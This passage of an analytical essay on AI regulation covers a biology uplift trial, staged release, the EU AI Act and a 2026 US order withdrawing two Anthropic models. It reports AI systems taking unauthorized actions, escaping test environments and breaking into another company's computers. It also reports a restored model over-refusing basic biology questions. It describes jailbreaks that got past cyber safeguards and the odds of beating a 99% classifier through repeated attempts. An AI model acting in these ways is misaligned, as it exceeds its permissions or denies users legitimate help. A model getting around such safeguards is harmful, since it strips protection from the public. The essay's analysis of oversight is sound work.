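The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

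The partial results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

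These figures suggest that Anthropic's test of written plans is a poor guide to what a novice can do at a laboratory bench, but they don't show that the 2025 precautions were unnecessary. The participants had a working laboratory and materials, and they did separate tasks instead of a whole project. Nobody tested trained biologists, teams, or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. ASL-3 for Opus 4 is an unsettled case by Hansen and Tickner's definition.

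To apply the expected-cost rule to such a result, suppose, purely for illustration, that novices with only the internet have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. If AI models multiply that chance by 1.4, they add about $400 million of expected harm a year. Filters that removed all of the added risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the cost, even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant. Withholding the models altogether, at a cost of $1 billion a year, would make sense only near the top of the range, where the added harm is about $1.6 billion a year. The weakest part of this calculation is the 1 in 10,000 baseline, which a trial of this kind cannot estimate.

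### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it delayed a model it had not begun to train, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Dario Amodei, no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

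Anthropic's previous slowdown was clearly triggered by Claude's unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work and could return only after their teams met set criteria. The November delay, by contrast, was for general improvements. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists better protection of the weights, work on alignment (making models act in line with human intentions) and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

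There can be evidence of risk even without an incident. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments that summer, and Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic lacked evidence about this particular model, but nobody could have had any before training it.

Separately, Anthropic held back the general release of some finished models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This may be the more useful precedent for a regulator. Testers can measure how often a classifier misses a dangerous request more easily than they can estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. A regulator could then base the restriction on evidence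 about the safeguard, and the developer would know what to fix.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its work is good enough. It had already told investors in October, before its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. It also released new versions of its leading models on November 9, so the delay did not interrupt sales. These objections make the delay a weak example of a company sacrificing a lot on little evidence, but they don't show that it was false, and the post accepts that something was moved.

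The cost is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day, but this may not mean that investors expected little loss, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his reasoning, C is higher for a company that waits alone than for one whose rivals must wait too. He wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is trying 14 days by itself.

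### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The dispute is about what governments should do while they lack evidence of harm. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should follow scientific understanding, and that governments should therefore help produce more of it. They want incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

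*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responds to this way of thinking with a concern about who produces the evidence. AI companies control access to their models and to the records of how people use them, so a high standard of proof lets them delay regulation by not looking for harm. Such a standard also leads governments to neglect harms that are slow, spread out or hard to measure. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which for decades called for more research into whether smoking was dangerous. Hansen and Tickner found the same tactic elsewhere, and suspect it explains why so many real risks came to be seen as false alarms.

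In practice the two groups want many of the same laws. Casper and his co-authors list 15 regulatory goals, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, most of which would give governments a lot of information while restricting companies very little. These measures have a small C, so the expected-cost rule justifies them on weak evidence. The groups differ more over restrictions with a large C, where a demand for evidence of marginal risk can determine whether a restriction is adopted.

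Both sides can cite the biology trial. Without it, the debate would still rest largely on written tests, which suggested a much larger effect. But one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which also had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and report that funders had no authority over the design, which is reassuring. Still, companies in this field are helping to pay for the best evidence about their own products, which is the situation Casper and his co-authors had in mind.

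The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on limited evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave it unprepared or make some risks impossible to reduce. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology may change faster than researchers can study it.

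Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He suggests treating safety rules the way companies treat software, releasing a rough version early and revising it often. This approach makes sense when nobody knows the probability of harm. But frequent revision also makes it hard to tell whether a change improves the rules or weakens them, as the argument over Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 shows, so each revision should come with published reasons.

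More research alone will not remove the dilemma. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after newer models had appeared. A regulator who wants a trial of this quality for every new model will usually get the results after the company has replaced that model, and will have to decide using evidence about an older one.

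## How limits on scale, duration and reach change the urgency

A regulator who has good evidence only about last year's model can still limit how much harm the new one could do. The size of the harm, which the expected-cost rule took as given, depends partly on how many people use the model, how long they use it, and what it is connected to. If the regulator allows the letter-writing model in two hospitals for one month, a fault can affect only the patients who pass through those hospitals in that month.

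Urgency here means how much irreversible harm can build up before the next chance to decide. Even a serious danger is not urgent if the regulator will still be able to step in while the damage is small or repairable. The regulator can then wait for better evidence, but waiting is not safe if most of the damage will be permanent by the next decision.

### How harm builds up

When harms happen one at a time, urgency is roughly the number of uses per day multiplied by the irreversible harm per use and the number of days until somebody stops the deployment. Suppose an update introduces a fault that makes the model misstate the dose in one letter out of 1,000. A hospital that writes 50,000 letters a year writes about 137 a day.

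| | Stopped after 7 days | Stopped after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital | about 1 wrong dose | about 12 wrong doses |
| 200 hospitals | about 190 wrong doses | about 2,500 wrong doses |

Only permanent harm counts towards urgency. If pharmacists catch nine out of ten wrong doses before a patient takes the drug, the largest figure falls to about 250.

Because the quantities multiply, a regulator can reduce one instead of another. Cutting the delay from 90 days to 7 prevents as much harm as cutting the number of hospitals from 200 to about 16. Requiring hospitals to compare a sample of letters with the prescriptions every week might therefore protect patients as well as a cap of about 16 hospitals would, while letting the other 184 keep using the model.

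The delay is the time people take to notice the fault plus the time they take to act on it. Wide use can shorten the time to notice. If investigators recognise a pattern only after ten wrong doses, a single hospital takes about ten weeks to reach that number, while 200 hospitals that pool their reports take about nine hours. But if the company then takes a week to agree on a shutdown, the single hospital adds one more wrong dose and the 200 hospitals add about 190. A widely used system therefore needs somebody with the authority to stop it quickly, as well as good reporting.

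### Harm that spreads through connected systems

The table is based on the assumption that each letter causes harm separately, which is reasonable while the model only drafts letters for clerks to read. If the hospital also lets the model write to the prescription database, a pharmacy's software may copy a wrong entry, and a nursing home's software may copy it from the pharmacy, so correcting the original letter would no longer undo the harm.

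Some harm also grows without further use of the system that started it. Suppose a model releases a malicious program that doubles the number of infected computers every day. One infected computer becomes 128 after a week and 16,384 after two weeks. Halving the number of computers infected at the start gains the defenders only one day. A cap on users is therefore nearly useless against this type of harm, and cutting the connections between computers works much better. Taleb and his co-authors reserve their argument about ruin for harm of this type.

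A limit on users would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because the model had not been released. The agents were able to do the damage because they could reach another company's computers from OpenAI's test environment.

Limits on reach can vary across the systems a model connects to. The OECD describes a study of wind farms in the Black Forest, where researchers didn't know how turbines would affect the capercaillie, a large woodland bird. They sorted the region into areas of different vulnerability and recommended keeping turbines at least a kilometre from the most important areas. A hospital could sort its computer systems in the same way. An AI model might read appointment times freely, propose changes to prescriptions for a pharmacist to approve, and have no access to the pumps that deliver drugs.

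### Reach and reversibility in the EU AI Act

EU legislators built similar measures into the AI Act, though not all of them, and they used them mainly to decide which duties apply.

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3*, point 65, defines as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

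The definition is precautionary because foreseeable harm is enough to meet it. It covers scale and the spread of harm, but not duration or reversibility. Its "reach" is also mostly commercial. A model that a million Europeans use to plan meals has a large market reach, while one that a single power company connects to its control room has hardly any.

The criteria for classifying a model fill part of that gap. According to *Article 51*, a model belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these criteria include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. The Commission adds that autonomy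 or tool use can be decisive, so the power company's model could still qualify.

Counting users is the weakest of these criteria for precaution, because the count rises only after deployment. It also misses much of what matters about scale, since a hospital with ten clerks and a website with 50 million visitors may each count as one business customer. Computation and capability tests have their own faults, but a regulator can apply them before anyone is exposed.

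Article 7 of the AI Act makes reversibility one of the criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list. The amended text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists eleven criteria for the Commission to consider. They include how widely people use the system or are likely to, whether a human can override it, whether the people affected can opt out, how many people it could harm, and how easily its outcomes can be corrected or reversed.

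An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible under this article, so a hospital can't argue that a second letter would easily undo the harm to a patient. But the Commission may add a use only if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The criterion can therefore hardly ever count in a system's favour, and it treats a rash that clears up in two days as no more easily reversible than a death.

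By contrast, the Act's definition of a serious incident, which providers of high-risk systems must report, covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". If an AI system blacked out a city for two days, a company could argue that the disruption was reversible because engineers restored the power, although any resulting death or serious injury would qualify separately. Legislators would have done better to use recovery time and lasting damage as the criteria in both places.

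### The value of a small start

Limits on scale and duration reduce the harm from a bad decision. They can also improve the next decision, because the regulator learns something before committing itself. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of learning first when deciding whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if better information may arrive later, the irreversible choice carries a hidden loss, because it gives up the chance to use that information. This loss matters even to people who don't mind taking risks. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an option value.

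Suppose there is a 15% chance that a new model is harmful. Full release over two periods gains 10 units if the model is benign (5 in each period) and loses 40 if it is harmful. A regulator could instead allow release at one-tenth of full scale in the first period, then choose between full release and withdrawal.

| | If benign (85%) | If harmful (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
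| Full release at once | +10 | −40 | 2.5 |
| Small trial that reveals the harm | +0.5, then +5 | −4, then withdrawal | about 4.1 |
| Small trial that can't reveal the harm | +0.5, then +5 | −4, then −36 | about −1.3 |

In this example, a trial that reveals the harm is worth about 1.6 units more than full release, even though it gives up most of the first period's benefits. A trial that can't reveal the harm is worse than either full release or no release, because society loses the early benefits and then suffers the whole harm when the regulator mistakes a clean result for evidence of safety. The trial has to detect a harmful model at least 71% of the time to do better than full release.

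Staging slows the release of some models that a regulator would otherwise have released in full, and lets others start that it would have blocked. If the regulator can only approve or refuse full release, it should approve this model when the chance of harm is below 20%. If a reliable trial is available, it should release the model in full immediately only when the chance is below about 11%, and allow a small start when the chance is between about 11% and 58%.

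These figures overstate the trial's value in one respect, because they assume that it never leads to the withdrawal of a benign model. If it led to the withdrawal of more than about 37% of benign models, full release would again be better.

In the 1974 analysis, information arrives while people wait. Myrick Freeman, another economist, pointed out in 1984 that some information comes only from going ahead, in which case option value can favour a little development over none. AI involves both kinds of information. A company can study a model's hacking skills in a laboratory while the public waits, but it can learn how tired clerks misread the model's letters only by letting some clerks use the model. Waiting is therefore worth more when the uncertainty is about hacking skills than when it is about clerks' mistakes.

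The whole argument requires that the regulator can still withdraw the model after the first period, which rules out published weights.

### Limits in practice

Governments and companies have placed such limits on crops, cars and AI models. The limits differ most in what has to happen before they are relaxed.

| Case | The limit | Who set it | What allows it to widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified crops, EU, since 2001 | Containment first, then field trials, then sale | EU legislators; authorities approve each step | A favourable evaluation of the earlier steps |
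| Tests of high-risk AI, EU | Six months, extendable by six; places and people named in a plan | EU legislators; national authorities approve the plan | Meeting the Act's requirements for sale |
| Cruise robotaxis, San Francisco, 2023 | 50 cars by day, 150 at night | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | The end of the department's investigation |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 selected organisations | Anthropic | Safeguards that Anthropic considers good enough |
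| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions, 2026 | A small group of testers | OpenAI | OpenAI's decision to admit more users |

The clearest statement of the idea is the "step by step" principle for genetically modified crops, in Recital 24 of EU Directive 2001/18. Developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones shows that health and the environment will be protected. Recital 25 adds that field tests must take place in ecosystems that the crop could affect, so a good result in a Spanish field doesn't show that the crop would be safe in a Finnish one. The OECD notes that the applicant has to demonstrate safety at the point of sale. Approval to sell must be renewed after at most ten years.

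In practice, few crops have reached the last step. The one modified crop that European farmers have grown commercially for most of this period, an insect-resistant maize, was approved in 1998, before the directive existed. Governments that disliked the crops voted against them or banned them at home, whatever the evaluations found. A staged rule amounts to a ban unless somebody will actually allow the next stage when the evidence supports it.

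Under Article 60 of the AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before selling it must submit a plan. Article 3 requires the plan to describe the test's "geographical, population and temporal scope". If the national authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may generally treat the test as approved. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police tests, and may leave at any time. After a serious incident, the company must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

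The article also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If the hospital's model counted as high-risk, a test in which it drafted letters for clerks to check would probably qualify, but one in which it changed prescriptions by itself would not.

The 2026 amendments widened this route. The European Parliament and Council explain in their recitals that the original article covered only the Act's own list of high-risk uses. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests in fields such as road vehicles and aviation, under national frameworks. Those frameworks must adopt most of Article 60's safeguards, but they need not adopt the one on reversible decisions. There is a practical reason for this, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake. But the safeguard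 is therefore missing where a single decision can kill, so these tests have to rely more on limits on speed, place and the number of vehicles.

Article 60 ties expansion to evidence less closely than the crop rule does. A company can extend its test from six months to a full year by notifying the authority and explaining why it needs more time, but it doesn't have to show that the first six months went well. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, so the Act has no equivalent procedure for the staged release of a general-purpose model.

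Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows what a cap on fleet size does and doesn't achieve. In August 2023, California allowed it to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. On October 2, with the cap in force, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

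Halving the fleet roughly halved the opportunities for such an accident, but each ride was as dangerous as before. The department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. It accused Cruise of initially showing officials a video that left out the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators. The cap was useful because it limited the number of cars on the road during those 22 days. It was never raised, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

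In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. The company said it would offer such models more widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and would try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

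This limit has a different benefit from the one in the two-period example. It is valuable mainly because it gives the defenders time to make repairs, which lowers the harm from a later release. It reveals very little about how criminals would use the model, because trusted users such as Microsoft's engineers are not going to attack hospitals. Months of quiet use by 50 trusted organisations would therefore not have shown Anthropic that the public could be trusted too.

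OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities instead of the whole model. After designating the model Critical in cybersecurity, it released a version to ordinary customers that refuses advanced hacking requests, kept the full abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to admit more users through a programme called Daybreak. Ordinary use could then grow quickly while few people had access to the dangerous abilities. But if somebody finds a reliable way around the refusals, those abilities will have as many potential users as the ordinary ones.

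In both cases, the company that profits from widening the limit also decides when to widen it. The crop rule gives that decision to public authorities, and even the weak procedure in Article 60 requires the company to tell an authority what it is doing. A regulator could combine the best parts of these approaches if, before the first stage begins, it wrote down which results would permit the next stage, which would reverse it, and by what date it will decide.

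### What a clean trial leaves open

Even if a trial finds no harm, the risk could still be surprisingly large. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this to doctors using the "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If none of n people suffers a certain harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which a trial of n people would find no harm only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

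Suppose 10,000 people use a new assistant and none of them comes to serious harm. The rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the company then offered the assistant to 1.2 billion people, as many as 360,000 of them could be seriously harmed. The true number may well be zero, but the trial is too small to rule out 360,000. To lower that limit to 1,000, the company would need a trial of 3.6 million people in which no one was seriously harmed.

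A regulator can also use the rule to decide how quickly to widen a limit. After a stage with n users and no cases, a stage with k times as many users could produce up to about 3k cases, whatever n is. A tenfold increase therefore risks up to about 30 cases, whether it is from 10,000 users to 100,000 or from 100,000 to a million. Starting from 10,000 users, the company would reach a billion after five such steps, each putting about 30 people at risk, instead of 360,000 in a single expansion. If each step took a month, the last users would get access about five months later. A regulator might accept 30 wrongly cancelled bookings per step but not 30 deaths. If the possible harm were death, it would want smaller steps or a larger first trial.

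The rule depends on three assumptions that often fail in AI trials. The first is that participants are a random sample of later users, but early users tend to be keen, careful and well informed. The second is that somebody would notice each case. The third is that the product stays the same. If a provider updates its model every month, its clean record is for a version it no longer offers, and how far that record applies to the current version depends on what has changed. The OECD reports a similar worry from the European Environment Agency, which observes that by the time clear evidence of harm exists, companies may have modified the technology and can claim again that it is safe.

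### Effects that appear only at scale

Some effects don't appear in a small trial, however long it runs, because they arise only when many people use the same thing. A navigation app that sends one driver down a quiet side street saves her five minutes, but if it sends 5,000 drivers there, they get stuck in a jam and the residents can't drive out. A trial with 50 drivers would show the time saved but not the jam.

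The OECD imagines a modern regulator who has to approve the first steam engines. It suggests that instead of choosing between a ban and free use, the regulator could have run small pilots and periodically reviewed the effects on health and the environment. The pilots would have been a good way to learn about exploding boilers but not about global warming, since ten engines don't measurably change the climate. To detect the warming, regulators would have had to continue the periodic reviews for a century or more.

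AI could have effects of both kinds. A trial in two hospitals can show how often the letter-writing model misstates a dose, but not what happens when every hospital in a country uses the model and the service fails for a day, or whether a generation of junior doctors who never write discharge letters becomes worse at spotting mistakes in them. Critics can fairly object that staged release gives the most reassurance about the harms that are easiest to find.

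Part of the answer is to choose who takes part in a trial, as well as how many. A company that wants to test its product on 1% of a country can pick people at random or include everyone in one region. Random selection gives a better estimate of individual harms. A regional release lets officials observe traffic jams, overloaded help desks and shared failures, and compare the region with its neighbours, but the region's inhabitants bear all the risk. Even a regional trial will not reveal effects that appear only across a whole national economy or after ten years.

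For those, defenders of staging reply that monitoring has to continue as the limits loosen. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience after sale so that they can correct faults immediately. Guidelines from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, summarised by the OECD, go further by making the government responsible for adjusting the rules. Under the guidelines, officials should tighten the rules if new knowledge calls for it, and may relax them if objective research shows that the dangers are smaller than expected.

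Like mandatory reporting, continued monitoring works for effects that build up slowly and can be detected by comparison with earlier figures. Monitoring is easier if some places adopt the system later than others, because officials can compare them. It works poorly for effects that appear abruptly once use passes some level, because the harm itself may be the first warning. Expanding use in smaller steps helps in those cases, because a company is then less likely to overshoot the level by a wide margin.

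Monitoring is also useful only if someone can still scale back or stop the deployment. California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars by letter because San Francisco residents still had buses, taxis and their own cars. If 200 hospitals have used a model to write letters for three years and dismissed the clerks who used to write them, a regulator who finds a fault may decide that switching the model off would do more harm than leaving it running.

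## Whether a hosted AI service can be confined or withdrawn

A hosted model is the easiest kind of AI to withdraw. The company behind the hospital's letter-writing model could, in principle, switch it off immediately for one clerk, one country or everyone. Governments have demanded such cuts only a few times, with uneven results. An American order against foreign users cut off every user, while a Chinese chatbot's website stayed open despite an Italian order against it.

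### How a hosted model reaches its users

People reach a hosted model in four main ways. They can use the provider's own app, software that sends requests to the model through the provider's programming interface, access resold by a cloud company, or a product that another firm has built on the model. The more companies there are between a person and the provider, the less the provider knows about that person.

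| Way in | What the provider usually knows about the user | Who else can cut access |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | Account, e-mail address, rough location, often a payment card | App stores, for new downloads |
| The programming interface | Which company holds the account, but not who its users are | That company |
| A cloud reseller | Often only what the cloud company passes on | The cloud company |
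| A product built on the model | Usually nothing about the person typing | The product's maker |

When a clerk asks a hospital's records program for a discharge letter, the program may add its maker's key, a long password that identifies a paying customer, and send the request through a cloud company. The model's provider may learn whose key it was, but it won't learn the clerk's name, hospital or citizenship.

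A provider can revoke an access key, which cuts off one customer and everyone who uses the model through that customer. It can refuse requests from internet addresses in a particular country. It can also leave the model running but block one function with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. Switching the model off for everyone is simplest, because the provider doesn't need to know anything about its users.

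### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

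Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

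The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing only a "national security threat". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. Nearly all these accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute.

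The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, that "until further notice" Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as customers abroad.

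Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government may have intended the worldwide shutdown, though it looks like the accidental result of a badly targeted order. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a second call that night. According to the official, Amodei had realised that he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to obtain a general recall.

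Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. According to the same official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, rejected its first changes. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

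Fable 5 returned on July 1 in Anthropic's own products, and soon afterwards through the cloud companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Even with a 99% block rate, an attacker may succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 69 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that notices 69 blocked requests from one account can close that account. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to look for such patterns, and says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

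### The evidence behind the order

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic says that many weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, which would mean the jailbreak added almost no risk.

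The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter from nearly 80 security executives and experts, who considered Anthropic's models good but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws.

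The government says it had its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, which contradicts Anthropic on the central fact. A group linked to China was also suspected of having gained access to Mythos. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, it was unclear which group this was or how it got in. Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak.

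The government has not published its tests, so outsiders have a detailed account from Anthropic and only brief assurances from the government. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI shortly before the order to stop publishing its evaluations. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this particular jailbreak. The reported rejection of Anthropic's first fixes suggests that government specialists saw a real problem, but that report comes from an unnamed official. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

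There is still a reasonable case for acting on a minor jailbreak. Amazon's team found a narrow way past the safeguards within about two days of the release, so somebody else might soon have found a broad one, and Fable 5 was available to anyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says it is likely that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also objects that no company could release a new model if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. An administration official answered that objection by telling Axios that other models had not reached the level of Mythos. That is a sensible distinction if the unpublished tests support it.

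### Proportion, review and cost

The order is harder to defend for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. A way round Fable's safeguards revealed little about Mythos, whose users had been vetted and deliberately given a version with fewer safeguards. Disabling Mythos took a defensive tool away from the NSA and from organisations that were repairing important software. Suspected Chinese access would have been a better reason, but the government has not made that case publicly.

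The milder remedy for Fable 5 was the new classifier, which didn't exist on June 12. A short withdrawal while Anthropic built the classifier would have been proportionate to a serious danger, but not to the minor one Anthropic describes. Sources quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed haste and clashing personalities for the government's use of "a blunt instrument" when it needed a more precise one.

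The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a poor reason to exclude Canadians. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department had no such power.

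No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting software for lawyers depends on Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 after its programmers in Canada lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once the models became available again.

The order also lacked an end date or a condition for ending it, which a provisional restriction needs most. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Sacks said the restriction could end when Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak but could do little about the government's security.

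On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for the criteria, the evidence and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, according to the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order before it went out and said that the law did not require a review. When Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on June 26, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

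Even so, the controls lasted only 18 days, probably because Anthropic, like OpenAI in Italy, could make the changes itself and wanted its customers back. But a quick end that depends on goodwill between a company and a minister does not replace a review procedure. A smaller company might not have been able to send engineers to Washington for two weeks.

Customers probably lost less than the scale of the shutdown suggests, because they had used Fable 5 for just over three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. The order was meant to improve safety, but it also interrupted safety tests by an ally. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating these two. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as a warning against depending on American technology. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and users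 quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout* complained that the returned model refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would cover how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find it. A government could use the same scale to decide between asking for a better filter and ordering a shutdown. But all four companies sell AI models, so a regulator would want to set the thresholds itself.

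### Italy's block on ChatGPT

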